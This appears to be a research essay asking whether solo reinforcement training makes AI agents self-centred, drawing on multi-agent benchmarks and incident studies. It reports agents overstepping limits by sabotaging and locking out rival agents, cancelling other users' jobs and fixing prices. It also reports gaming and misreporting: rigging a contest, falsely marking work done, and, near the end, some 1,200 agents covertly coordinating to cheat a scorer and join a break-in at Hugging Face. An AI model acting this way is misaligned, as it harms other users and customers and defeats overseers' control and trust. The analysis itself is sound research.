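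The results show that solo training doesn't always make models withhold help, but it could still make withholding more likely. Developers don't publish enough detail to compare how much solo training each model received, and o3 may have had more than the others. Another stage of training could also have cancelled the effect in Gemini and Claude.

A comparison among OpenAI's models is somewhat more favourable to the hypothesis. The three reasoning models answered 62% to 77% of automatic requests, while GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason at length before answering, answered 87%. GPT-4.1-mini still completed the fewest tasks in free play because it did the rest of the job so badly. It differs from the others in much more than reasoning, so this is a hint at most. The reasoning models' low rates could equally come from something else OpenAI does.

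Many parts of training could explain a model's score, from the SFT examples to the choice of problems for reinforcement learning. Some companies also write down how a model should treat other AI systems. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and tells it to bring the same values to its dealings with other AI systems as to those with people. The quoted version dates from January 2026, after the release of Claude Sonnet 4, so it can't explain that model's score. But it shows that a company may train directly for behaviour towards other agents, which would make the effects of solo training hard to see.

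Using ten copies of one model may also have exaggerated the differences. If each copy of o3 waits for another to send first, mild reluctance can stop the whole group, while a group of generous agents never has this problem. In the public goods games, o1 contributed more alongside GPT-4o than among its own copies. Automatic requests don't solve this, because the replies still come from other copies. Placing one o3 among nine scripted agents that always share would show how much of its withholding was a reaction to its partners.

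Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, but related tests suggest that no developer's models are the most helpful in every setting. Cassel and colleagues tested five newer models in seven settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to offer practical help to an agent stuck on a mathematical proof, doing so in 29% of sessions. When helping meant giving up places in a queue for shared computers, Grok 4.3 gave up the most and GPT-5.5 came second, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaged over all the settings, which included comforting an agent, Claude came first and GPT-5.5 last.

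Cassel and colleagues also describe a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which agents competed for scarce resources. Claude models mostly shared. Gemini 2.5 models attacked other agents in 50% of trials, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the best at helping when it required no sacrifice. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, attacked in 83%. In open bargaining, the ranking of OpenAI's and Google's models can reverse. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro typically began by claiming 82% to 92% of the available gains, while GPT-5.2 reasoned about fairness.

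Claude and Gemini also favour their own model families. In one setting, Claude gave resources to a partner 51% of the time when the partner was GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, and 15% of the time when it was Claude labelled as GPT-5.5. This favouritism probably doesn't explain the two models' high scores in the company experiment, because the prompt there identified teammates only by number.

How much a model must give up to help also affects whether it helps. In another setting, Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to monitor conversations between agents, some of them hostile. Claude always stepped in when doing so left fewer than three other conversations unchecked. In half of the hostile conversations, it stepped in less often as the number left unchecked rose. Helping when there is nothing to give up is therefore a minimal test, and failing it, as o3 often did, is more worrying than declining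 to help when there is a tradeoff.

Newer models often help without any encouragement. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested four 2026 models with separate tasks and no shared reward. The models made a change that another agent needed in 29% to 70% of tasks on one benchmark and in 47% to 89% on another.

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of RLVR. Running the company experiment, in which help takes a single action, on two checkpoints of the same model would be a good way to do that. Small open models might fail at the bookkeeping, as GPT-4.1-mini did. A shorter version, in which an agent with no tasks of its own receives one clear request and either answers it or doesn't, would avoid that problem.

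## The same work done alone and in a team

In the company experiment, every agent had its own tasks and could only help the others with theirs. Most tests of teamwork instead give a group one job and measure the coordination gap, which is the difference between the group's success and that of a single agent doing the whole job.

An agent working alone has all the information, including its own earlier decisions, and has nothing to merge at the end. Two agents have to describe things to each other and fit their halves together, and they will sometimes get this wrong even when both are working toward the same result. A coordination gap therefore measures how much worse a particular model does in a particular kind of team than alone, but it can't show why. Both scores also come from the same finished model, so the gap can't show what RLVR contributed.

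### Two features in one codebase

The Outlines case comes from CooperBench, 652 tasks that Khatua and colleagues built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that are likely to touch the same code. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so any two paired features are compatible. A lone agent builds both features. In a team, each agent builds one feature in its own copy of the code, with up to 100 actions, and can message the other at any time. The team succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

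| Model | One agent succeeds | Two agents succeed | Share of solo successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 73% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on roughly a quarter of the tasks as teams, a little over half as often as they did alone.

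The size of the gap between solo and team scores can be misleading. GPT-5 completed 132 fewer tasks in pairs than alone, while the weakest Qwen model completed only 11 fewer because it could do so little alone. Yet GPT-5's pairs completed six times as many tasks as Qwen's. This matters for the hypothesis because developers use solo coding training to raise the solo score. If training raised that score and left the team score unchanged, the gap would widen even though the model had become no worse as a teammate. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore include the team score as well as the gap.

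Larger teams did even worse. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Presumably each extra agent brought another feature, so more had to go right. But if each feature had kept the roughly 83% chance of success it had in pairs, teams of three would have succeeded 57% of the time and teams of four 47%, more often than they actually did.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but the messages made no difference to the final success rate. GPT-5 succeeded on 27.9% of tasks both with and without the messaging tool. Messaging did help agents avoid editing the same lines, and GPT-5's success with a plain git merge rose from 13.9% to 20.4%. But the researchers' other merging methods resolved many of the same conflicts when the agents had not exchanged messages.

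The agents' messages mostly left out what the code should do. In one task on the template library Jinja2, two agents exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, about a function that both had to change. They agreed on which lines each would edit, but one then reported the wrong default value for the other's new setting, and neither noticed.

### Sorting the failures

Khatua and colleagues attributed 42% of failures to wrong expectations about the partner's work, 32% to broken commitments, and 26% to poor communication. With only 50 runs, each share could be off by more than ten points.

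One exchange is about as close to self-centred framing as anything in the benchmark. Two agents were adding new text formats to the same file. Agent A was adding a format for GUIDs, a kind of identification code, and had explained that its pattern included the surrounding curly braces. A warned that if B added the GUID format to its branch too, "that WILL create a merge conflict". B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's format. The merged program kept B's version, which lacked the braces, and A's tests failed.

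B did its partner's job and displaced the partner's work after being clearly asked not to, which counts as both working alone and overriding. But an agent that cared only about its own feature would have left out the GUID format. B seems to have wanted both features in the result and to have chosen a bad way to include them. Its prompt also included an instruction to prevent any merge conflicts, and B may have thought that putting everything in one branch would do that.

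Many of the wrong expectations are ambiguous in the same way, because even a willing partner would find it hard to keep in mind a program it can't see while changing its own.

Broken commitments don't match any of the three signs well. In one run, an agent promised to add two settings to a piece of code and marked both as done, but had added only one. An agent working alone could make the same false report to a user.

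Poor communication is the category of failure closest to withholding. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred, and the partner never answered, although a reply would have taken a single message. But the category also includes vague answers and unclear updates, and even if all of it were withholding, it would make up only about a quarter of all failures.

Successful pairs sometimes divided the work explicitly, reserved line ranges for each other, or offered the partner a choice between two complete plans, although nobody had told them to negotiate this way. The behaviour was rare, but it is hard to reconcile with a general habit of treating partners as obstacles.

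### Easy puzzles with the information split

Programming tasks mix the difficulty of the work with the difficulty of sharing it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used small mazes that most models can solve alone. Each of two agents received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. The score measured how far along a correct route they got.

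The study also gave a single agent both half-maps, so it had exactly the same information as the pair and had to combine it in the same way. About a third of the 32 models did noticeably worse with two half-maps than with a full one. Nearly all of them did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. The table gives average scores out of 1.

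| Type of puzzle | One agent, full information | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as timetables | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A lone agent's performance drops by 0.026 to 0.049 when it has to combine two partial views. Splitting the views between two agents lowers performance by a further 0.103 to 0.273, which is 80% to 86% of the total drop. So most of the loss comes from having to work through a conversation.

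That loss is almost certainly due to a lack of skill. The two agents share one answer and one score, and neither can reach the answer without the other's information, so even an agent that cared only about finishing its own task would have every reason to talk. The puzzles therefore show how large a gap a lack of skill can produce by itself.

The mistakes are often ordinary. In one maze, two copies of the model Grok 3 identified each square by a pair of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. In a logic puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o mini held six clues each. They took turns announcing one clue per message, never asked each other for anything, and stopped before sharing several of the clues. An observer who saw only the unshared clues might have thought the models were withholding them. They got 1 of the 12 answers right.

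Sun and colleagues recovered about 38% of the gap by adding instructions to the prompt. Agents had to say where each claim came from, ask the partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and check the partner's working before finishing. The instructions described how to collaborate but gave no new reason to do so, and the reward stayed the same. The average conversation fell from 18.2 turns to 15.9, so longer conversations don't explain the gain.

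Davidson and colleagues found an even simpler remedy for weak models. They had o3 write the opening message, then replaced o3 with a copy of the weak model, and the pair did much better. At that point o3 had seen only half the map, so it couldn't have given away the route. Its message set out a coordinate system and the starting position. Such a message is unlikely to make an unwilling model cooperate, so unwillingness probably wasn't why the weak models had done poorly.

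### Do stronger reasoners make worse partners?

In the mazes, larger models and those that reason at length generally did better in pairs than smaller, ordinary ones, with some exceptions such as Grok 3, which did worse than Grok 3 mini. These results tend to count against the idea that solo training on maths and code makes models bad at sharing work, because the models with the most of that training should then lose the most. The models that lost the most were often distilled ones, which developers train to imitate a larger model. For example, GPT-5 nano fell far behind GPT-5.

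Sun and colleagues found that the gap shrank steadily as general ability rose. GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 with a copy of itself. On constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly outscored the same models working alone. More capable models tend to have had more RLVR, so their greater ability could be hiding harm from it. Still, these results make it unlikely that solo training ruins a model's ability to exchange information.

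In the company experiment, o3 often withheld information. In the mazes, it began by proposing a shared notation, asking for the squares it couldn't see and suggesting a next step. The obvious difference is that the company gave each agent its own tasks and earnings, while the maze had one route for both agents. So o3 doesn't treat every task as its own. It may still treat a task that way when the prompt assigns the task to it, but that is a narrower claim than the hypothesis.

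CooperBench also assigns each agent its own feature, and GPT-5 lost over 40% of its solo successes there, compared with about 6% of its solo score in the puzzles. Individual assignment could explain part of the larger loss. But the programming tasks are also much harder, and coding agents have to keep each other informed about code that keeps changing, while a puzzle agent can type out everything on its map. Giving two coding agents joint responsibility for both features, with everything else unchanged, would help separate these explanations.

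### Ability and coordination in a shared world

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALEM, a survival game in which coordination can be scored separately from other work. Three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. An agent can do some of this alone, but other jobs require two or three agents to act on the same target at the same moment, or one to finish within a few steps what another has started. The table shows results at the hardest setting as percentages of the maximum reward for each kind of job.

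| Model | Ordinary jobs | Coordinated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no messages | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, least reasoning | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no messages | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 4.6 | 5.5 |

A model can do ordinary jobs well and still coordinate poorly. GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro at ordinary jobs but far worse at coordinated ones. It also scored lower on coordination than an open Gemma model that completed half as many ordinary jobs.

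GPT-5.4 traded with its teammates more than any other model did, at about 49 trades per run against 29 for Gemini, but it revived fallen teammates only half as often. That mixture doesn't suggest indifference, so its scores may not be a sign that it was working alone. The coordinated jobs also demand precise timing, which even a willing agent can get wrong.

Messages mattered a lot in ALEM, unlike in CooperBench. Gemini used them to agree on targets, assign roles and decide when to act, and without them its coordination score fell by more than two-thirds. An agreement to strike the same rock on the next turn is short, and both agents soon find out whether it worked, whereas agents that edit separate branches may not discover a misunderstanding until the merge.

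Reasoning also helped. Reducing it nearly halved Gemini's coordination score, and removing it lowered Gemma's by over a third. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, by contrast, GPT-4o contributed far less when asked to reason first. The two results are compatible because only the public goods game gives a model a private reason to hold back. Reasoning can help a model work out what a joint plan requires and also notice when it would gain by keeping its points.

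### How newer models share code and facts

CooperBench tested only models from 2025. Anthropic has compared later generations of Claude in its game-building swarms, but without a lone agent as a baseline. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in a group shared a forum and a code repository.

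The researchers tracked how many proposed changes were merged into the main version of the game, and how much of the code in the files each agent worked on had been written by others. In swarms of 80, agents on the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 sets of changes respectively and left most of them unmerged. The agents tended to abandon changes that conflicted. Agents determined to push their own work through at others' expense would presumably have kept trying.

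Sonnet 5's agents shared a substantial amount of code and had a high rate of merging, which shows that a newer model need not move towards working alone. Without Sonnet 5, the results would have looked like a steady move in that direction, because the agents of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview kept to their own files. Nothing public explains why Sonnet 5 was different. The games were poor in every case, so a high rate of merging does not prove that the joint product is good.

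Anthropic also ran a scattered-facts test like the one by Li, Naito and Shirado. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and the facts known to all four favoured the wrong one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups running on the other Claude models.

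Groups in the earlier study averaged about 30%, so Mythos 5's 85% is a large improvement. Those agents shared one goal and could speak freely, so their low scores were probably not due to unwillingness to cooperate. The improvement shows that the problem is not inherent in language models or in whatever solo training Mythos 5 received.

Another Anthropic experiment bears on why coding partners fail to take account of each other. An agent had to make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so an agent that compared them carefully could identify the liar. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. If anything, the weaker models were too trusting, whereas Khatua and colleagues conjectured that training makes models too suspicious of claims they can't check. In CooperBench,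 an agent may accept a partner's message as true but not use it because it fails to work out what the message implies.

### When a team beats the same number of loners

Communication can also produce large gains. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) compared teams of communicating agents with the same number of agents working independently. Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Because recent models do well on it, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that rarely completes a game.

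Every agent in a team received the whole task. The agents had no assigned roles or leader, and they shared a log where they could post findings, failures and working solutions. Their instructions in the prompt were to try different approaches and to adopt a teammate's approach only when it had clearly done better.

Teams of three completed 4.6% of games, while at least one of three independent agents succeeded in 1.4%. It would take 13 independent agents to match the team of three, and 33 to match teams of five, which completed 8.0%. On one game, 64 solo attempts all failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. A lone agent with five times the usual number of moves didn't come close on that game, so the team's advantage wasn't just from having more moves.

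A small example shows where such gains come from. Suppose a task has two steps. Agent A needs one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B needs four hours and then one. Working separately, B finishes first, after five hours. If they share results, A solves the first step in one hour, B solves the second in another, and the team finishes in two. In general, if *X*ᵢⱼ is the time agent *i* needs for step *j*, the two finishing times are

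independent agents: minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ

communicating team: Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ

Working as a team never takes longer than working alone, provided that sharing takes no time and the agents can recognise when a step is complete. If all *k* agents make discoveries at the same constant rate *λ*, a team takes *m*/(*kλ*) on average to complete *m* steps. If the agents copy one another and explore only *g* different directions between them, the average time rises to *m*/(*gλ*).

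With one step, the two formulas are identical. Park and colleagues think this helps explain their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks in which the official tests run only at the end. A single agent succeeded 52.5% of the time and a team of two 60.7%, but at least one of two independent agents succeeded 62.4% of the time. The last figure slightly overstates how well two independent agents would do in practice, because a user without the official tests might pick the wrong attempt.

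Communication is also worthwhile only if it helps more than putting the same effort directly into the task. When five agents had to share the number of moves given to one agent, they did worse than a single agent on both games the researchers tried. Anthropic likewise found mixed results when 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws. Agents running on Mythos Preview and sharing a forum found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. But the independent agents had to search particular parts of the code, and within those parts, the two methods used a similar amount of computation per flaw.

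The team advantage doesn't contradict the gaps in CooperBench and the puzzles, because the comparison is different. In the puzzle games, no agent started with information that the others lacked, and the team succeeded if any one member completed the game. The agents didn't have to merge their work, and an agent could ignore a confusing message and lose little.

Agents in these teams also gave up their own ideas. In one task, four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol tried to make the smallest program for recognising handwritten digits. They started with four different designs, but when one agent produced a design that worked well, the other three adopted it within ten minutes, and each then improved a different part. After 96 hours, they had a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human version.

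A self-centred agent that wanted a high score would also adopt a teammate's better design. Publishing one's own discoveries is better evidence of cooperation, but the prompt asked for that. The safest conclusion is that agents have the skill to build on one another's work when they can use a reliable score to identify which work is worth adopting, a condition much like that of RLVR.

How well Sonnet 4.6 worked in a team depended heavily on the set-up. Sharing discoveries multiplied its success in the puzzle games, but in the game-building swarm it left most of its changes unmerged. When Anthropic gave its agents incompatible instructions, they sabotaged one another.

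## Agents with separate assignments: sabotage, crowding out and mutual help

The sabotage occurred in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, after seeing similar conflicts in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own computer and instructions to rewrite a Python program on a fourth, shared computer. Each agent had to convert the program to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. They had four hours, and none of them knew at the start that the others existed.

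The shared computer could run only one of the three versions as the official one, so the agents kept replacing one another's work. Every model Anthropic tested quickly concluded that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down rival programs, locked one another out and sometimes disguised their own work as a rival's.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them into four outcomes. One agent could shut the others out by force, all but one could give up, all three could accept a truce, or the episode could never settle. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

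The newer models were less gentle than these endings suggest. In some runs, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents locked the others out, then undid this and made peace. Anthropic points out that a more capable model can also use force sooner, so capability alone doesn't make an agent treat others better. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

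### Rivals or colleagues with other orders?

This is the plainest form of overriding, and it is much harder to excuse than a bad merge. It fits the part of the hypothesis in which a model treats others as obstacles. But the set-up pushed the agents towards conflict, because their instructions were incompatible and nobody had told them. An agent whose work keeps disappearing also has some reason to suspect an attacker.

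The truces suggest that much of the aggression came from agents mistaking conflicting orders for hostile aims. Agents often stopped fighting once they worked out that the others had conflicting orders. They removed their harmful programs, left apologies and asked for a human to step in. An experiment could measure how much of the sabotage depended on this mistake by telling each agent at the start that two others had different orders. Any sabotage that remained would be better evidence of self-centred framing.

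Anthropic suspects that the outcome of such a conflict depends on whether a model considers what the other agents want and how they will react, and on how autonomous the model is. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider the other agents. Developers want agents to get past problems without help, but an agent that is good at this may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

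Solo training could plausibly contribute to both. In the coding episodes that Li and colleagues used, nobody else changed the files, so an unexpected change could only be a fault to fix. The all-or-nothing score also rewarded persistence. These two conditions would explain why an agent keeps restoring its own version. They explain less well why the agents so quickly decided that somebody was working against them, since solo episodes contain no opponents either.

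The difference between model generations is also some evidence against the hypothesis. If more solo RLVR made models more self-centred, and newer models have had more of it, Mythos 5 should have been the worst of the group. Unknown differences in training limit this comparison, as they did in the company experiment, but a model can clearly be very good at long solo tasks and still settle nearly every dispute of this kind.

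### Crowding out without hostility

Agents can also ruin one another's work without meaning to. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. To get their jobs through, the agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

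The incentives resemble those of the public goods game. Asking more often helps one agent if the others hold back, but when all of them ask more often, hardly any get served. Anthropic also notes that copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a bad idea that one person in ten might have had can occur to every agent at once. The result is therefore poor evidence about motive, because an agent that cared about the others but didn't foresee that they would do the same could also have flooded the queue.

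Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied crowding out more systematically in *Worse Together*, a paper written for the Anthropic Fellows Program. They built 77 scenarios in four environments where several people depend on one resource, and plan to release 74 of them as the benchmark MAMUBench. Researchers share a computing budget, programmers share a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients share a clinic's calendar, and friends or travellers share a food order or a booking. Each user has their own goal, and nobody gives the agents a common one.

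The study compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served all users. The figures below are for two Claude models, and the agents in each team could message one another. The budget and merge queue figures are the share of the best achievable value that users obtained. The clinic figures are how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

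| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

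These gaps include the difficulty of sharing information, as in the puzzles that Sun and colleagues used, and the added problem of deciding whose job should wait, which the puzzles didn't involve. In one budget scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens in total, but the budget was 100 million.

Splitting such a budget evenly can be the worst choice. Some of the jobs had two stages, each worth 12 points, and the second stage depended on the first. Suppose three users each have one such job, the two stages use equal amounts of the budget, and the budget covers one whole job. If the agents share it equally, each job gets two-thirds of the way through its first stage and the group scores nothing. If two agents stand aside so that the third can finish its job, the group scores 24. Paliskara and colleagues found that spending on unfinished work was associated with lower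 scores in larger teams.

Agents also became less active as the teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 82% to 25%. A model that treated its user's jobs as its own to complete should at least have tried to run them. The inactivity looks more like the way people in a large group each assume that somebody else will take charge.

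### Overriding other users

In the budget scenarios, agents could cancel or shrink other users' jobs. Opus 5 agents never did this without consent, while Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times per run and the GPT and Qwen models between 3.9 and 7.1 times. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. A few errors would matter for Sonnet 5's low figure, but they could hardly account for the whole difference between developers.

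Runs with such interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it, so an agent that cancels a colleague's unimportant job may be acting for the group, though in a high-handed way. It would be self-centred only if it wanted room for its own user's work rather than for the most valuable work, and we can't tell which it wanted from the number of cancelled jobs.

Claude models were less careful in the group orders and bookings. At least one agent made a change that went against the special request in 72% of Opus 5 runs, 74% of Sonnet 5 runs and 65% to 77% of runs with the two GPT models. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with each Claude model.

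Much of this came from timing. The user's request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had it in view at the decisive moment in only 47% to 67% of runs. The agent honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in view, and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't. Timing can't explain the cases in which the agent had the request in view and the final order still went against it.

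In the clinic, the agents had nearly the opposite problem. They did too little for the patients they represented and were too reluctant to disturb others. The calendar was full, so helping an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked their patient for a later day instead of moving anyone. Sonnet 5 agents often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department.

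### Which remedies worked

Paliskara and colleagues tried changes suited to each environment.

| Shared resource | Change | Result for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Add a lead agent told to rank jobs by value | Better than one agent for all, in groups of four and eight |
| Merge queue | Tell everyone the priority order, and have a lead drop the last item | 97% of the best value for both |
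| Clinic calendar | Tell agents to book the same day, before the call ends, and to act on news from other callers | Success rises to 95.3% and 91.8% |
| Group orders and bookings | Block the final order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% and 62.3% of failed runs succeed when repeated |

The last row should be compared with simply repeating the failed runs, which succeeded in 45.5% of cases for Opus 5 and 30.3% for Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than that. The clinic teams beat the single agent only after receiving rules that the single agent didn't have, so that comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better.

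These changes gave agents a priority order, a person in charge or a message they would otherwise have missed, but not a new reward or a different user. Agents indifferent to other users should have gained little from most of these changes, so the large improvements suggest that a lack of skill and a poor set-up caused most of the losses. However, house rules against overriding others only partly helped the Claude teams, and overrides continued.

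Like the team benchmarks, the study tested only finished models. It recommends research on training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. That could well help, but if a team doubles its score when somebody takes charge, that is weak evidence that its members lacked concern for one another.

### When an agent should put its own user first

Each of these agents works for a particular person, which is easy to forget when they share a score. A researcher who delegates a job hasn't agreed to come last whenever somebody else's job is worth more. An agent that asks for its user's share of the budget, explains why the work is urgent and declines a bad compromise is doing what its user would expect, and is no more self-centred than a lawyer who represents only one side.

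An agent takes loyalty to its user too far when it uses means that the user had no right to authorise. The researcher can't authorise an agent to cancel a colleague's job, even if the software allows it, and the person who wanted a program in Rust can't authorise an agent to lock out two others. A reasonable user would also accept some limits without stating them. In Anthropic's example, a user who asks an agent to buy new shoes doesn't want them at any price.

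Agents can also be wrong to give way. In several runs of the three-language experiment, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which version performed best. One Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and handed over the program, which ended the conflict peacefully. But they gave up what their users had asked for because of a contest that only the agents had agreed to. Stopping and asking a human, as agents did in many of the truces, respected all three users better.

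Loyal agents can also cooperate at the expense of others, such as customers. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale prices, and instructed each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched one another's prices through the public listings.

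According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, training against one of these faults can produce another. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business, the model lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated market. The behaviour disappeared once Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. This links particular training to how a model treats other agents more directly than anything in the three-language experiment does, but the training involved opponents rather than problems that a model solves alone.

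A test of the self-centred framing hypothesis should therefore check whether an agent ignores claims its user would recognise, such as a colleague's right to finished work, or withholds help its user would be glad for it to give. Testing only whether the agent favours its own user is too broad.

### Twelve hundred agents that were supposed to work alone

The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from agents that nobody had asked to cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test and meant each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what followed. Two of the three researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research,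 an AI safety organisation.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They were mainly trying to cheat the test's automatic scorer, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most agents shared discoveries freely, even when sharing didn't help with their own task. Agents that were about to run out of time passed their notes to others. The investigators noticed no free-riding, although agents preferred work that might help them too. They found a few explicit trades, which made up a very small part of the activity. In the company experiment, by contrast, o3 agents tried to bargain over single facts.

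Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could end their own run or make their own task impossible, so that the others could learn from the result. In one kind of experiment, the result would arrive only after the volunteer had submitted its work and stopped running, so the volunteer could gain nothing from it. One agent reasoned that its message would help its peers after it stopped running, and called this altruistic.

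A model that treats every task as its own and other agents as background would not do this. OpenAI says it keeps agents apart in most of its training, so training mostly alone evidently doesn't rule out such behaviour. It is less clear whether these agents cared much about one another.

### How much did the volunteers give up?

Many volunteers had little left to lose. Recruiting agents looked for others near the end of their allowance. Some volunteers also believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen an answer by improper means. They were wrong about how the scorer worked, but since they expected to fail, they would have seen nothing to lose in risking failure.

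A small calculation shows how little concern for others such a choice requires. Suppose an experiment lowers the volunteer's own chance of passing by *d* and raises the chance of each of *n* other agents by *q*. Let *w* be the weight that the volunteer gives to another agent's success, where 1 means as much as its own. It should volunteer when

*w* × *n* × *q* > *d*

In an invented example where 300 other agents each gain one percentage point and the volunteer loses five, *w* need only exceed 1/60. If the volunteer expects to fail whatever it does, *d* is zero and any concern for the others is enough. Agents in a large group can therefore make sacrifices even if they care about one another only very slightly. A completely self-centred agent would have a *w* of zero and no reason to volunteer, so volunteering still counts against the extreme version of the hypothesis.

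Agents with more to lose hesitated. The one that first proposed the experiments with delayed results prepared to run one itself, but decided that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit and withdrew minutes before submitting. Another still had a very large allowance and worried about wasting it, but agreed after others urged it on and it reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". A third had promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours, until another agent pressed it to keep its word. These agents were weighing their own success, and some of them agreed as much because of pressure as out of generosity.

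The joint project could also help each agent pass. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and a general way to fool the scorer would have let them all pass. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the break-in around the same hour found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer. Only 21 gave helping their peers or the group as a reason, and 25 were carrying out an assignment from another agent. An agent could have several reasons, so the 21 may have had selfish ones as well.

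Of the three goals that would earn the same score on a solo task, "the grader passes it" fits most of this activity best. An agent with that goal will work alone when there are no other agents, and join a group when that looks more likely to get it past the grader. The goal doesn't fit the agents that gave up on passing and then helped others pass.

The group was not always considerate either. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Others complained that someone had overwritten their files despite a request to wait. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint about an agent that blocked a shared queue and ignored requests to pause, much like the agents in Anthropic's queue experiment.

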